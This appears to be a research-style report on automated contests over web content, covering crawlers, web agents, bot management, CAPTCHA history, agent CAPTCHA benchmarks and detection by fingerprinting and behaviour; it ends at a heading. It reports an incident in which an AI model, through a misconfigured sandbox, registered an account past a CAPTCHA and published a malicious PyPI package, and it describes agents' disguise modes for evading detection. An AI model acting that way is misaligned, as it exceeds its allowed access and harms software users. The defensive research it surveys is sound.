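# Defensive and acquisitive agents: how automated contests over online content evolve

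## Who collects, who defends, and what is each side after?

Websites serve both people and software. Much of the software consists of acquisitive agents, programs that take content, goods, accounts or other value from an online service for a company or a single user. They take, for example, text for training a language model, a competitor's prices, concert tickets for resale, or the money in somebody's account. Site owners run defensive agents against them. These programs decide, usually without human involvement, whether to admit, test, mislead, charge or block a visitor.

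According to *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026), the web's design assumed that a visitor was one person, moving at human speed, reading for personal use and answerable for their conduct. Giving such a visitor free access cost little. A program that opens three pages because its user wants a train ticket fits most of that description, while one that opens a hundred thousand pages overnight fits none of it.

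### The path of one request

A visit begins when a browser or other program requests a page. The request includes the network address it came from and a line of text called the user agent, in which the sender names its software, truthfully or not. If the visitor followed a link, the request often also includes a Referer header (the standard spelling), which names the site that contained the link. Some crawlers, programs that fetch many pages automatically, first read robots.txt, a public file in which a site's owner can ask crawlers to stay out of some or all pages but cannot force them to.

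On many sites, a request reaches a content delivery network before it reaches the site's own server. Companies such as Cloudflare and Akamai run these networks, which keep copies of pages on machines around the world. The defender can block the request there, before the site has used many resources on it, but has little more to go on than the network address and the declared name. If the request passes, the page can run a script that reports technical traits of the browser and how the visitor moves through the page. These signals feed into bot management, the combined tests, scores and rules a site uses to sort human from automated visitors. If the result is unclear, the visitor may face a CAPTCHA, an automated test meant to be easy for people and hard for software. Later, the site can require a login, limit how many pages one account opens, or check an order before shipping it. The site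 gathers more evidence at each stage but also uses more resources on the visit.

Besides allowing or refusing a request, a defender can answer very slowly, serve misleading pages or ask for payment. Refusal is still common. SEOmator's *GEO Data Report, October 2026* (2026), which a vendor of search-marketing software compiled from Cloudflare's public statistics, reports that 38.9% of crawler requests ended in a "4xx" error in October 2026, up from 33.1% in January. These errors include missing pages as well as refusals, so the figure overstates blocking. Defenders also mistake some people for software, and each of these false positives loses them a reader or customer.

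### What the collectors want

Two identical requests can differ greatly in value to a site, depending on what the sender will do with the page. Cloudflare rebuilt its classification around the sender's purpose in July 2026. Lee and Becker's *Your site, your rules* describes separate classes for crawlers that train models, crawlers that build a search index, agents acting on a person's behalf, checkout, and data collection such as price monitoring.

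**Training crawlers** gather text that a developer feeds into a model. The site pays for the bandwidth, computing, logging and delivery network that each visit uses, as TechRadar's *Meta's AI bots drain publisher pockets with 9 billion Q2 2026 requests* (2026) points out, and nothing built into the finished model directs readers back to the site. *State of the Bots* (2025), by TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI firms for access, describes weeks of intense crawling followed by near silence. This is probably because developers collect text for particular training runs. A site may get a licence fee in return for its text. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023, but they doubt that licensing will fully replace the advertising and referral income publishers have lost.

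**Answer-fetching crawlers** collect pages that a chatbot or search product uses to answer questions. They either index pages in advance or open them when a question arrives. Meta runs one crawler for training and another for answers. DataDome (2026), which sells bot management, counted 5.3 billion requests from the training crawler in the second quarter of 2026 and 3.75 billion from the indexing one, whose volume had grown by 163% in three months. This kind of crawling affects news sites most, because questions about current events need pages newer than the last training run. On TollBit's network in the second quarter of 2025, national news sites received almost five answer-fetching requests for every training request. An answer may cite the page and bring it a reader, or it may make the visit unnecessary.

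**Web agents** are AI systems that operate a browser to carry out a task for one user. In 2025, 77% of their interactions took place on product and search pages, according to *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026), which summarises data from the security firm HUMAN Security. A shop may welcome these visits, since the user sometimes has money to spend, but a site funded by advertising has less reason to. Digiday's *When bots look like buyers* reports that agents often read a page without producing an ad impression, and that a few advertisers have withdrawn spending because they could not tell agents from readers.

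How sites should treat these visitors is disputed. Bandara and colleagues argue that an agent should inherit the access rights of the person it represents, within rate limits. TollBit holds that no automated visitor has a legitimate reason to present itself as human. An agent that declared itself and was admitted would satisfy both, but an agent that declares itself loses access to sites that block declared agents. Cloudflare announced that from 15 September 2026 its default for new sites would block agents and training crawlers on pages with advertisements, while still admitting search crawlers. Amazon and Perplexity, an AI search company, have gone to court over a similar dispute.

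**Bots that grab tickets, stock or accounts** are after things that only one party can hold. A ticket bot pays the asking price, so the seller loses nothing on the sale, but customers who must then buy from a reseller bear the cost and complain to the seller. Attacks on accounts bring the site only fraud losses and support work. HUMAN Security saw attempts to take over accounts fall by more than 30% during 2025, while attacks that began after a successful login rose fourfold, and a defender who checks visitors only at login will miss these later attacks.

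Scrapers are programs that extract chosen data from web pages, often without identifying themselves, and they can serve any of these purposes. A site owner who finds one in the logs may learn what it took, but not whether the text was used to train a model, generate an answer or compile a rival's price list.

### The search bargain

For most of the web's history site owners had a good reason to let crawlers in. A search engine copied their pages and sent back readers, to whom they could show advertisements or sell subscriptions. Search crawlers read a site perhaps twice, or less, for each visitor they delivered, write Belson and Rhea, in *The crawl before the fall… of referrals*, the Cloudflare post that in July 2025 introduced a measure of the exchange. For a chosen period and platform:

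crawl-to-refer ratio = HTML pages requested by the platform's crawlers ÷ HTML page requests whose Referer header names the platform

A ratio of 100 means that a company takes 100 pages for each visit it sends back. In the week of 19 to 26 June 2025, Anthropic's ratio was 70,900, while that of Mistral, a French AI company, was 0.1, or ten visits for each page taken. Google's ratio for the month of June was about 14. *Publishers facing existential threat from AI, Cloudflare CEO says* reports that Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, put Google's ratio at 18 that year, up from two a decade earlier. The article also notes that Cloudflare was about to release a tool for blocking AI crawlers.

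The 2025 numbers still circulate as if they described the present. SEOmator's monthly series from the same Cloudflare source shows how far they have moved (pages per referral; October runs to the 30th):

| Platform | Jan 2026 | May | July | Sept | Oct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 47,778 | 12,873 | 1,913 | 548 | 484 |
| OpenAI | 1,308 | 1,065 | 255 | 340 | 782 |
| Perplexity | 111 | 138 | 295 | 2,372 | 4,049 |
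| Mistral | 22 | 50 | 29,943 | no referrals counted | no referrals counted |
| Google | 3.7 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

SEOmator attributes the hundredfold fall in Anthropic's crawl-to-referral ratio to Claude's products, which started sending people to their sources. Perplexity's ratio rose because its crawling grew much faster than its referrals.

OpenAI's jump in October is mostly a measurement artefact. Links from ChatGPT stopped passing a Referer header, so Cloudflare could no longer count many of the visits. SEOmator's own site, which can also identify visits from ChatGPT by a tag in the link, recorded a 48% rise in them that month. Belson and Rhea had already warned that people who click a link in Claude's phone or desktop app arrive without the header, which inflates the ratio by an unknown amount.

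Duane Forrester, writing in Search Engine Journal, found seven different values for Anthropic's ratio of pages crawled to readers referred, ranging from 2,237 to 70,900. All were published within about 13 months and credited to Cloudflare. The values covered different periods, and a platform's figure combines its training crawler, which cannot refer anybody, with crawlers that can. The ratio also depends on which sites are sampled. Across TollBit's publishers, there were 454 referrals from Google for every 100 visits by its crawler in the second quarter of 2024, and 312 a year later. The later figure is about three readers per page crawled, at a time when Google was crawling about 14 pages per reader referred across Cloudflare's wider network.

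So the ratio is a poor basis for ranking companies, and a worse one for a permanent blocking rule. The claim that AI platforms send few readers is better supported, because it does not depend on crawl volume. TollBit's *The Data Acquisition Stack Scraping Your Site* (2026) reports that AI applications supplied 0.12% of referrals to its publishers in late 2025, compared with 80.5% from Google. Even if missing headers hid several times that many AI visits, the gap would still be very large.

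Google's main crawler serves both search and AI features, so a site owner who blocks it to protect their text also gives up the largest source of readers.

### How much of the traffic is automated?

Bots made 57.5% of requests for web pages in June 2026, according to Cloudflare, whose figure is the most quoted for that year. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*, also gives a figure of 53% from the security company Thales, and quotes an analyst at the research firm PitchBook who says there is no standard way to measure bot traffic because no provider sees the whole web. The Thales figure is for 2025 (Ticong, 2026, *Bots Now Outnumber Humans Online as Chrome Becomes Their Top Disguise*) and includes the 40% of all traffic that Thales classes as "bad bots".

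Bots make up a majority of requests for pages, but not of all requests. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) also used Cloudflare's data, but counted requests of every type, and put bots' share at 35.49% for the third quarter of 2026. The share is probably lower because a person's browser fetches dozens of images and scripts along with each page, whereas crawlers mostly fetch the text. HTML made up 72.9% of AI bots' requests in October.

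Most of this automation is not AI. In SEOmator's breakdown for October 2026, 54.6% of classified requests came from bots with no AI purpose, 35.0% from people, 6.3% from AI bots and 4.0% from mixed-purpose crawlers such as Google's. Akamai (2025) found that AI bots made up nearly 1% of bot traffic on its network, even after growing by 300% in a year. HUMAN Security measured a nearly 80-fold rise in web agent traffic during 2025, but agents still accounted for only 1.7% of AI-driven traffic at the end of the year.

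AI visits make up a larger share of publishers' traffic than these averages suggest. TollBit counted one AI visit for every 200 human visits at the start of 2025 and one for every 31 by the last quarter. In the first half of 2026, its European publishers received one for every 33. In Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds* (2026), DataDome said that some individual publishers get one for every ten. Finer comparisons are harder to confirm. The same article reports that TollBit's median European site received four times as many AI scrapes as its North American counterpart, but neither Cloudflare nor DataDome could find that gap in its own data.

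Cloudflare, Akamai, HUMAN Security, Thales and DataDome all sell bot management, and TollBit earns money when publishers charge AI companies, so each does better when site owners worry about bots. They are also the only parties that see traffic across thousands of sites, which leaves little independent data to check them against. None of them can measure how much disguised automated traffic they miss, because a scraper that passes for a person is counted as human. Their shared finding that automated traffic is growing faster than human traffic deserves some trust, because it holds across networks with different customers and methods, but their estimates of how much traffic is automated deserve less.

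### When a contest is an arms race

Vendors and journalists call all of this an arms race. The term is useful if it means that each side changes its behaviour in response to changes by the other. Growing traffic does not fit that definition, and neither does steady improvement on one side while the other does not change.

Emmons (2025), in *AI Pulse*, describes a case from Akamai in which a media company began responding very slowly to AI training crawlers on 14 July 2025. Most of the crawlers cut back soon afterwards, though ByteDance's and Meta's took longer, and Emmons saw no switch to disguise. This was not a race, because the crawlers withdrew when the defender adapted. Emmons describes evasive scrapers, by contrast, as adapting whenever sites introduce new controls. These scrapers produced nearly three times as much traffic as AI bots on Akamai's network.

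Emmons also suggests that demand moves to scrapers once a site turns the declared crawlers away. That may be right, but one customer's logs cannot establish it, because they show which crawlers stopped visiting but not where the AI companies got the text instead. Akamai also has a commercial interest in the claim, since it sells an anti-scraping product.

TollBit makes a similar argument from a wider sample. The number of sites that blocked or redirected AI bots rose by 336% in the year to mid-2025, and TollBit believes this pushed AI developers towards software-controlled browsers, whose visits look like a person's. Blocking is probably one reason for the shift, but developers would have wanted these browsers anyway, because they let an agent fill in forms and use pages that a simple crawler can't handle.

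Much of the progress on the acquiring side comes partly from work that wasn't aimed at any defence. A vision model trained to read street signs and scanned documents, for example, will also get better at solving CAPTCHAs. If site owners then make the test harder, they have adapted to the software, but a race begins only when someone trains software on the harder test.

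## What happened to the CAPTCHA?

CAPTCHAs provide the longest record of this kind of contest. Sites have used them for more than 25 years, and researchers have published attacks for nearly as long, so we can often tell when a design stopped working. For most of that time, people wrote attack software for a particular test. Since 2025, general-purpose AI models have also been able to solve many CAPTCHAs, and the designs that still stop them are new and little tested.

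### Distorted text and the "win-win" argument

The search engine AltaVista introduced an early form of CAPTCHA in 1997 because programs were flooding its index with web addresses. Around 2000, Yahoo adopted a test that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had designed, to keep programs from opening email accounts in bulk. Visitors had to type a word displayed in bent or speckled letters. Most people could read the word, but the software of the time for reading scanned documents could not.

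Von Ahn, Blum and colleagues supplied a theory in *CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security* (2003). They took their approach from cryptography, where the security of a code rests on a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve quickly. A CAPTCHA rests on an unsolved AI problem instead. In their definition, a test is an (α, β, η)-CAPTCHA if it meets two conditions:

- at least a fraction α of people pass it with a probability greater than β;
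- anyone who has a program that passes with a probability greater than η can turn it into a solution to a hard AI problem, meaning a program that answers at least a fraction δ of the problem's instances correctly, each within a time τ.

"CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security" described CAPTCHAs as a win-win situation. Either no program passes the test and the site can tell people from software, or a program passes and AI researchers gain a solution to a problem they had been unable to solve.

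The argument's weak point is the word "hard". A problem counts as hard if no current program solves it and AI researchers agree that a solution would be difficult to find, so the guarantee is only as reliable as their forecast. Few of the tests that sites used also came with a proof of the second condition. In *Breaking Visual CAPTCHAs with Naive Pattern Recognition Algorithms*, Yan and El Ahmad (2007) defeated several with methods too simple to teach researchers anything about vision. The definition of a CAPTCHA also compares people with programs, and doesn't cover a program that forwards the picture to a person and pays for the answer.

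Yahoo's test lasted about three years. In *Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter*, Mori and Malik (2003) used a general method for finding objects in busy scenes to read 92% of the test's words. This was close to the kind of result von Ahn and colleagues had hoped for. Designers then pushed the letters together. By 2005, Microsoft researchers had found that software could read single distorted letters at least as well as people but had trouble telling where one letter ended and the next began. Attackers kept defeating individual versions, but crowded text stayed in use for roughly another decade.

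### Books, house numbers and picture grids

reCAPTCHA, which also came from Carnegie Mellon, put the visitors' effort to use from 2007. It displayed two words from scanned books and newspapers. The system already knew one of them, and used it as the test. The other was a word that text-recognition programs had failed to read reliably, and the visitor's answer counted as a vote on what it was. Visitors deciphered more than 440 million such words in the first year. Google bought the company in 2009 and added photographs of house numbers from its Street View service in 2012.

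Automated tools could read distorted text with over 99% accuracy by 2014, according to Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*. The best-known result came from Google, where Goodfellow and colleagues had built a neural network to improve maps by reading house numbers in Street View photographs. They found that it also solved 99.8% of reCAPTCHA's hardest text puzzles. Distorted text had therefore lasted about 14 years after Yahoo adopted it. AI researchers solved a hard problem, as the win-win argument predicted, but they solved it for other reasons and the test failed as a side effect.

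In December 2014 Google replaced the text with a tick box. It scored the visitor's browser and behaviour in the background to decide whether a tick was enough, and a visitor with an unclear score had to pick out, say, every picture of a bus in a grid. Less than two years later, Sivakorn, Polakis and Keromytis (2016), in *I Am Robot*, automatically solved about 71% of these picture puzzles. A complete solution took until 2024, when the software in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer) passed the test every time, in no more rounds than people needed. Its classifier put the right label first on only 82.4% of pictures, but it could still pass because reCAPTCHA offers another puzzle after a mistake.

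Plesner and colleagues also found that this version of reCAPTCHA relied heavily on cookies and browsing history. By then the picture grid was mostly a second check on visitors Google knew little about. Google's next version dropped the puzzle and only returns a score, but sites often fall back on the old grid when a visitor scores badly, because otherwise they would lock out real people with unusual histories. That is probably one reason grids remained common after software could solve them.

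### The market in paid solving

Attackers could pay people to solve CAPTCHAs instead of waiting for better software. In *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010), Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues studied services that passed each puzzle to a worker, usually in a low-wage country, and returned the answer within seconds. A customer could buy a thousand solutions for about a dollar. The pay offered to workers fell from as much as $10 per thousand solutions in 2007 to between 50 and 75 cents in 2010.

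Prices have changed little since, if advertised rates are a fair guide. In the mid-2020s, most publicly listed prices for common types of test were between 50 cents and three dollars per thousand. A test that defeats every program does nothing to stop this market, because any puzzle that is easy for visitors is also easy for paid workers.

Motoyama and colleagues concluded that a CAPTCHA is best judged by comparing the price of solving it with the value of what it protects. At a dollar per thousand solutions, the test adds a tenth of a cent to each attempt. That can ruin a spammer whose comments are each worth less, but a ticket reseller will hardly notice it. Sixteen years later, the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 made the same observation in *GPT-6击穿48道地狱级验证码，最聪明的AI，遇上最笨的人类* (2026), that a question meant to establish who is visiting has become a cost, because the visitor can outsource the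 answer.

### What the tests ask of people

Searles and colleagues provide the best measurements of the human side, though they predate the current AI models. They first looked at 200 of the most popular websites and found CAPTCHAs on 120. They then recruited 1,400 people through Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, who solved 14,000 CAPTCHAs of the types in use at the time. For comparison the researchers collected the fastest attacks they could find in the literature:

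| Type of test | People: seconds | People: accuracy | Software: seconds | Software: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 | 50–84% | under 1 | 99.8% |
| reCAPTCHA picture grid | 15–26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% |
| hCaptcha picture test | 18–32 | 71–81% | 14.9 | 98% |

News reports often cite these numbers as proof that bots beat people at CAPTCHAs, but they allow only a rough comparison. The software results come from separate papers, each with its own sample of puzzles. The researchers had no record of the right answers for distorted text, so "accuracy" means agreement between two or more participants who saw the same image. Ignoring capitalization raises that agreement to between 73% and 93%. Even so, people were at least nine times slower than software on distorted text, and they no longer had a clear advantage on the picture tests.

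Half of the participants in the main study knew they were there to solve CAPTCHAs. The other half thought they were testing account-creation forms, and they took longer on nearly every type of CAPTCHA. The largest statistically significant difference was 57.5%. Solving times also rose with age, by an average of 0.09 seconds per year. Participants rated sliding and rotating puzzles among the most enjoyable, even though these took longer than typing out letters.

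In a follow-up study, 174 of the 574 people who started gave up before the end, and those creating accounts were 120% more likely to do so than those who had agreed to solve CAPTCHAs. The difference suggests that studies which ask people directly to solve CAPTCHAs understate the nuisance. A site owner can't use these figures directly to estimate lost customers, because the participants were earning about a dollar, whereas a customer may want the product badly or have a rival shop open in another tab.

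Visual tests also exclude people who cannot see them, so many sites offer a spoken version. That gave attackers a second target. Plesner and colleagues cite an early study whose software solved up to 71% of audio CAPTCHAs.

### Agents that meet a CAPTCHA on the way to something else

Unlike a dedicated solver, a web agent is meant to do tasks such as booking a table or filling in a form, and the CAPTCHA is an obstacle on the way. The agent looks at the page, reasons about it, clicks, and looks again. This makes it more flexible than the image classifier of 2024 but slower and, at first, much less reliable.

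Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* shows the difference on the same test that Plesner and colleagues had beaten completely. It tested three models from 2025 across 75 trials. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 60% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 56% and GPT-5 28%. They did worst on puzzles where an object spread across several squares of the grid, solving no more than 2% of them. GPT-5 had the lowest score largely because it reasoned for so long and revised its selections so often that the test expired. Roundtable sells systems for proving that a visitor is human, so it gains if CAPTCHAs look weak, but it reported lower success rates than the academic attack did.

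Four academic benchmarks cover more designs. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains 225 puzzles of 20 modern types. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) introduces 27 types designed to stop web agents. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) varies the conditions around ten families of puzzle. *Invisible in Space, Visible in Time* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) hides the answer in moving dots.

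| Benchmark | Published | Condition | Best agent | Score | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 2025 | existing types of puzzle | OpenAI o3 | 40.0% | 93.3% |
| Liu and colleagues | Feb 2026 | new types aimed at agents | GPT-5.2 | 5.9% | 98.8% |
| Song and colleagues | June 2026 | clean page | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | – |
| | | cluttered page | Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.2% | – |
| | | harder variants | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.0% | – |
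| | | process checks | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.0% | – |
| Zhang and colleagues | Sept 2026 | moving dots | GPT-5.4 | 20.8% (guessing: 16.7%) | 99.6% |

The scores do not show a trend over time, because each row measures different puzzles. Liu and colleagues, some of whom had also worked on Open CaptchaWorld, measured progress by testing newer models on a few of the older puzzle types. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle that asked for a particular animal, and between 80% and 90% of a harder type called Bingo, in which the visitor swaps two pictures to complete a line. Less than a year before, the best agent had managed 40% across the whole collection. The choice of types to retest may account for some of that gap, but the gap is probably too large for that to explain all of it.

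They argue that most existing CAPTCHAs break down into short steps, each of which an agent can check before going on. The 27 new types are meant to prevent this. Some reveal their information only over time, and others require the visitor to remember something no longer on the screen or to drag a piece to an exact position. People needed 31 seconds on average. More reasoning hardly helped the agents. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.6% at its lowest reasoning setting and 3.2% at its highest.

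The low scores partly reflect how the researchers chose the puzzles. They tried each candidate type on Gemini 3 Flash and kept it only if the model solved fewer than 30% of a pilot set and people solved more than 90%. This is a reasonable way to build a defence, but because it selects puzzles that a current model fails, models released afterwards will be a better test of the designs.

Liu and colleagues also argue that attacking their puzzles would be prohibitively expensive. Running GPT-5.2 cost $3,122, or $6.02 a puzzle if it attempted all 519. However, its scores on each type are all multiples of 20%, which suggests it attempted five puzzles of each type, at about $23 a puzzle. Either way, each success cost more than $100. But the argument rests on the most expensive model in the comparison. Gemini 3 Flash achieved more than half of GPT-5.2's success rate for a total of $6.50, or roughly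 40 cents per solved puzzle. That is still over a hundred times what a service using human solvers charges for common tests, so an attacker who wanted to save money would hire people.

### Checking how the visitor got there

Song and colleagues' benchmark measures whether an agent can find the answer separately from whether it behaves plausibly while doing so, which a single pass rate combines. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.0% of the puzzles on a clean page with no additional checks. Its score fell to 79.2% with irrelevant and misleading content around the puzzle, and to 62.0% on the harder variants, which exist for five of the ten puzzle families.

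The process checks had a far larger effect. They accept a correct answer only if the recorded clicks and drags are consistent with working the puzzle out. On the eight families that support these checks, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 88.0% to 23.8%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best performer, fell from 71.3% to 45.0%. This brings the CAPTCHA close to background scoring, where a site judges behaviour and may not need a puzzle.

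It is unclear how much security such checks would give a real site. Song and colleagues' main results compare models with one another, not with people, so the share of honest visitors who would fail remains an open question. The low scores may also reflect a lack of relevant training, since developers have trained agents to reach correct outcomes and few had reason to care whether the steps looked right.

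Zhang and colleagues instead rely on human eyesight. Each of their 600 puzzles is a three-second video of moving dots, some of which form a word, an object or a walking figure. Any single frame looks like noise. The shape appears only because its dots move differently from the background, which people notice without effort. Thirty people got 99.6% right. Most agents scored within a few points of the 16.7% expected from guessing among six options, and the best, GPT-5.4 operating the computer directly, reached 20.8%.

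A control experiment makes the reason fairly clear. When Zhang and colleagues removed the moving background and changed nothing else, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 13.8% to 68.0%, and that of GPT-5.4, working through a browser tool, rose from 16.8% to 61.7%. So the agents could handle the page and recognise most of the words and many of the objects, but could not separate them from the background. Moving human figures remained difficult even without the moving background, with a best score of 29.5%.

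However, six options are too few for a working defence. Liu and colleagues hold that a CAPTCHA has failed if software passes half the time, and that the pass rate has to be close to zero because a program can try again. If a site asked for three correct answers in a row, guessing would succeed about 0.5% of the time (one sixth cubed). People with an accuracy of 99.6% would still pass nearly 99% of the time, but they would have to do three times the work.

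### Why the reports of autumn 2026 disagree

In September 2026, the press published conflicting reports on whether AI models could solve CAPTCHAs. On the 7th, Lausson's *« I'm Not a Robot »* (2026) reported that, according to an OpenAI engineer, GPT-6 Astra had finished all 48 levels of a notoriously irritating CAPTCHA game. On the 11th, Dellinger's *AI Models Can Crack Everything But CAPTCHAs* (2026) described Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 struggling with an ordinary CAPTCHA. The security expert Bruce Schneier compared the two reports in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (2026) and wrote, "It's hard to know what to believe right now."

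Much of the conflict disappears on a closer look at what each model did. The game, by the independent developer Neal Agarwal, is a parody. 爱范儿 lists levels in which the player must find a hidden character in a crowd, draw a perfect circle or park a car. Finishing it is impressive because it takes a wide range of visual and motor skills. But the game protects nothing, and we can't tell from a completed run how many attempts the model needed or how it would fare on a site that also examines the visitor's browser and history.

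The Mythos 5 story comes from a safety investigation. Anthropic was running the model through a cybersecurity exercise that was supposed to have no internet access, but a configuration error left the connection open. The model set out to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and needed an account to do it. Capelouto (2026), in *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too*, wrote that the CAPTCHA had stumped the model. According to InternetUA's *Небезпечна помилка Anthropic* (2026), the model read a distorted word correctly but spent so long on the picture questions that they kept expiring.

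Although the CAPTCHA "stumped" Mythos 5 at first, Anthropic reports that the model went on to register the account and publish the package. Slowness also held back GPT-5 in Roundtable's trials, and faster models could overcome this weakness even if their vision didn't improve.

The Mythos 5 run was also at least six weeks old when the news about GPT-6 Astra appeared, a longer gap than the headlines implied, because Anthropic had stopped all such exercises on 23 July 2026. Neither report gives a success rate. The GPT-6 Astra report describes a success that a company's own engineer chose to publicise, and the Mythos 5 report describes a single run that became public because something had gone wrong.

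Systematic results for these models would be stronger evidence than the two stories, but none of the four benchmarks includes GPT-6 Astra or Mythos 5. Even Zhang and colleagues' paper, published in the same month as the stories, tested only models from early 2026 or before.

### Years or months?

The time it takes to defeat a CAPTCHA has become shorter. Yahoo's word test lasted about three years, and crowded text lasted roughly a decade after that. Attacks partly solved picture grids in less than two years and completely solved them in nearly ten. The retested puzzles from Open CaptchaWorld went from difficult to mostly solved in under a year.

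The older intervals are not quite comparable with the recent ones. They ended when a researcher set out to defeat a particular test, so a design could survive for a while because nobody had tried very hard. Now any new general-purpose model that is better at vision or at using a browser weakens the CAPTCHAs that relied on what earlier models did badly, even if nobody set out to defeat them. Designers therefore have to guess what models will still be bad at next year.

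Fewer and fewer tasks can tell people from programs. Plesner and colleagues describe a good CAPTCHA as marking the boundary between the most intelligent machine and the least intelligent human, since it must admit every person and no program. Reading, recognising objects and simple logic no longer separate the two. In the tests of 2026, motion, memory over several steps and precise handling of the page still did, but developers of web agents are working to improve the last two for their own purposes. Motion may remain difficult for agents for longer, because fewer everyday tasks on the web depend on it. Zhang and colleagues say that they have measured a gap in current agents and do not claim that it is permanent.

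Liu and colleagues can automatically generate practically unlimited new puzzles for 25 of their 27 types, so an attacker gains little by storing old answers. But a model that has learned how a type works would solve the new puzzles too, and the site would then need a new type.

On this evidence, the newer puzzles will probably stay useful against general-purpose agents for months, or perhaps a year or two for those based on motion. That estimate is uncertain because it rests on a handful of designs, and no large site has published results from using them. It also applies only to software, since paid workers could solve any of these puzzles from the first day.

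## How can a site recognise software once puzzles fail?

A site that no longer trusts puzzles can use the evidence every visit carries about where it came from, which software made it and how that software behaved. Bot management products turn this evidence into a score or a verdict, usually without showing the visitor anything. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) checked 350,174 landing pages for four common products and found at least one on 35,786 sites. Two thirds of those sites used the version of reCAPTCHA that only returns a score. The real numbers are higher, because many sites use such products only on login or checkout pages.

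### The layers of evidence

The first thing a site learns about a visitor is its network address. Commercial databases record which addresses belong to data centres, which belong to home internet providers and which have recently sent abusive traffic. Few people browse from a data centre, so a visit from one is suspicious. But an address identifies only the network, not the software using it, and an agent running on its user's laptop has the same address as the user.

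A site can also recognise software by traits of its connection. Before loading a page securely, a browser or script sends the site a list of the encryption methods it supports. The contents and order of this list depend on the software, so a site can often spot a simple script posing as Chrome before sending it any of the page.

Fingerprinting means recognising a visitor's software from technical traits of the browser or connection. Once the page has loaded, a script on it can read browser traits such as version, screen size, installed fonts and number of processor cores. Few traits identify a program on their own, but a combination may be rare. Traits that contradict each other suggest that the program is misreporting some of them.

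Behaviour takes longer to observe. It includes typing rhythm, scrolling, pointer movements, and the order and timing of page requests. Account history takes the longest. An account with four years of shoe orders and a few returns looks more credible than one opened this morning.

### Agents on protected test sites

*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) compared what common defences stopped with what the evidence could have revealed. The researchers built nine test sites, each with a different defence or combination of defences. The defences included robots.txt, a filter on declared names, a CAPTCHA, Google's background score, Cloudflare's free tools, and proof-of-work, which makes the visitor's computer do a calculation before it gets the page. The researchers sent three basic scrapers, three programs that automate a browser, and six web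 agents, which usually had to open a site and submit a short form. They recorded 1,383 usable visits in early 2026, including some they made themselves.

Two of the six agents got past every defence, though one did so with only one of the two models the researchers tried. Telling agents to change their approach when a site blocked them did not raise the overall success rate.

Yet the same visits contained enough evidence to identify the agents. Fayolle and colleagues trained a classifier to say which program had made a visit, or whether a person had, and tested it on visits it had not seen:

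| Evidence available to the classifier | Visits classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Connection only | 45.4% |
| Network address only | 59.6% |
| Address and connection | 80.6% |
| Browser only | 93.1% |
| All three | 99.3% |

The classifier could identify agents that run in a company's data centre from their address and connection alone. It could tell apart agents on the user's own computer only when it also had data about the browser. An agent can therefore pass a defence and still be recognisable, because the defence may not collect the identifying evidence, or may not act on it.

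Some agents have a disguise mode meant to make them look human, but it often made them easier to detect. One agent failed against two or three of the nine defences in its ordinary mode, depending on the model, and against five in disguise. Disguise modes tend to change some traits and leave others alone, which produces combinations that real browsers rarely show. However, one of another agent's two disguise modes did slightly better than no disguise.

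The weakest part of the study is its sample of people. The researchers supplied all the human visits themselves, from two Linux laptops. Some of the agents ran on the same laptops, so the classifier could not rely on hardware differences to tell them from people, which is a point in its favour. But the result does not show how often the classifier would mistake a stranger with an old tablet for an agent.

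### How agents type, scroll and click

Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, used a broader sample of people and added behavioural data. They had seven agents and 56 students book a flight, shop and post in a forum on a mock website. Each agent made 1,000 attempts across the three tasks, and each student did every task three times. The researchers rated classifiers by F1 score, which accounts for missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 when there are none. A classifier that used only browser traits scored 0.82, while one that used only typing, scrolling and pointer movements scored above 0.99.

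The agents were easy to recognise partly because their developers had not tried to make them act like people. An agent that can read a page's code does not need to explore the page as a person would, and one that has already composed its text does not need to pause while typing. Wang and colleagues expect the difference between agents' and people's behaviour to shrink if developers start making agents imitate people.

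The researchers also tested the classifiers on a task missing from the training data. The score for behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80, depending on the task, so the classifier had partly learned how each agent fills in one form. Adding browser traits brought the score back to between 0.93 and 0.97, but this recovery is probably overstated. The students used their own computers, while the agents mostly ran on the researchers' machines or in data centres, so the classifier could separate people from agents by their equipment.

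In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) classified visitors by their behaviour on the page, the timing of their requests, and technical traits of the connection and requests. The test pages included a quiz whose answer buttons had hidden labels that did not match the visible text, to show whether a visitor was reading the screen or the page's code. With a complete record of each visit, a simple classifier told six agents, three crawlers and people apart without error, but after three requests its F1 score was just over 0.6. Wang and colleagues likewise found that accuracy kept rising for about three minutes when they used behaviour alone, and for about one minute when they combined it with browser traits. A site that must decide on the first request can use little of this evidence.

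### Judging how a visitor solves a problem

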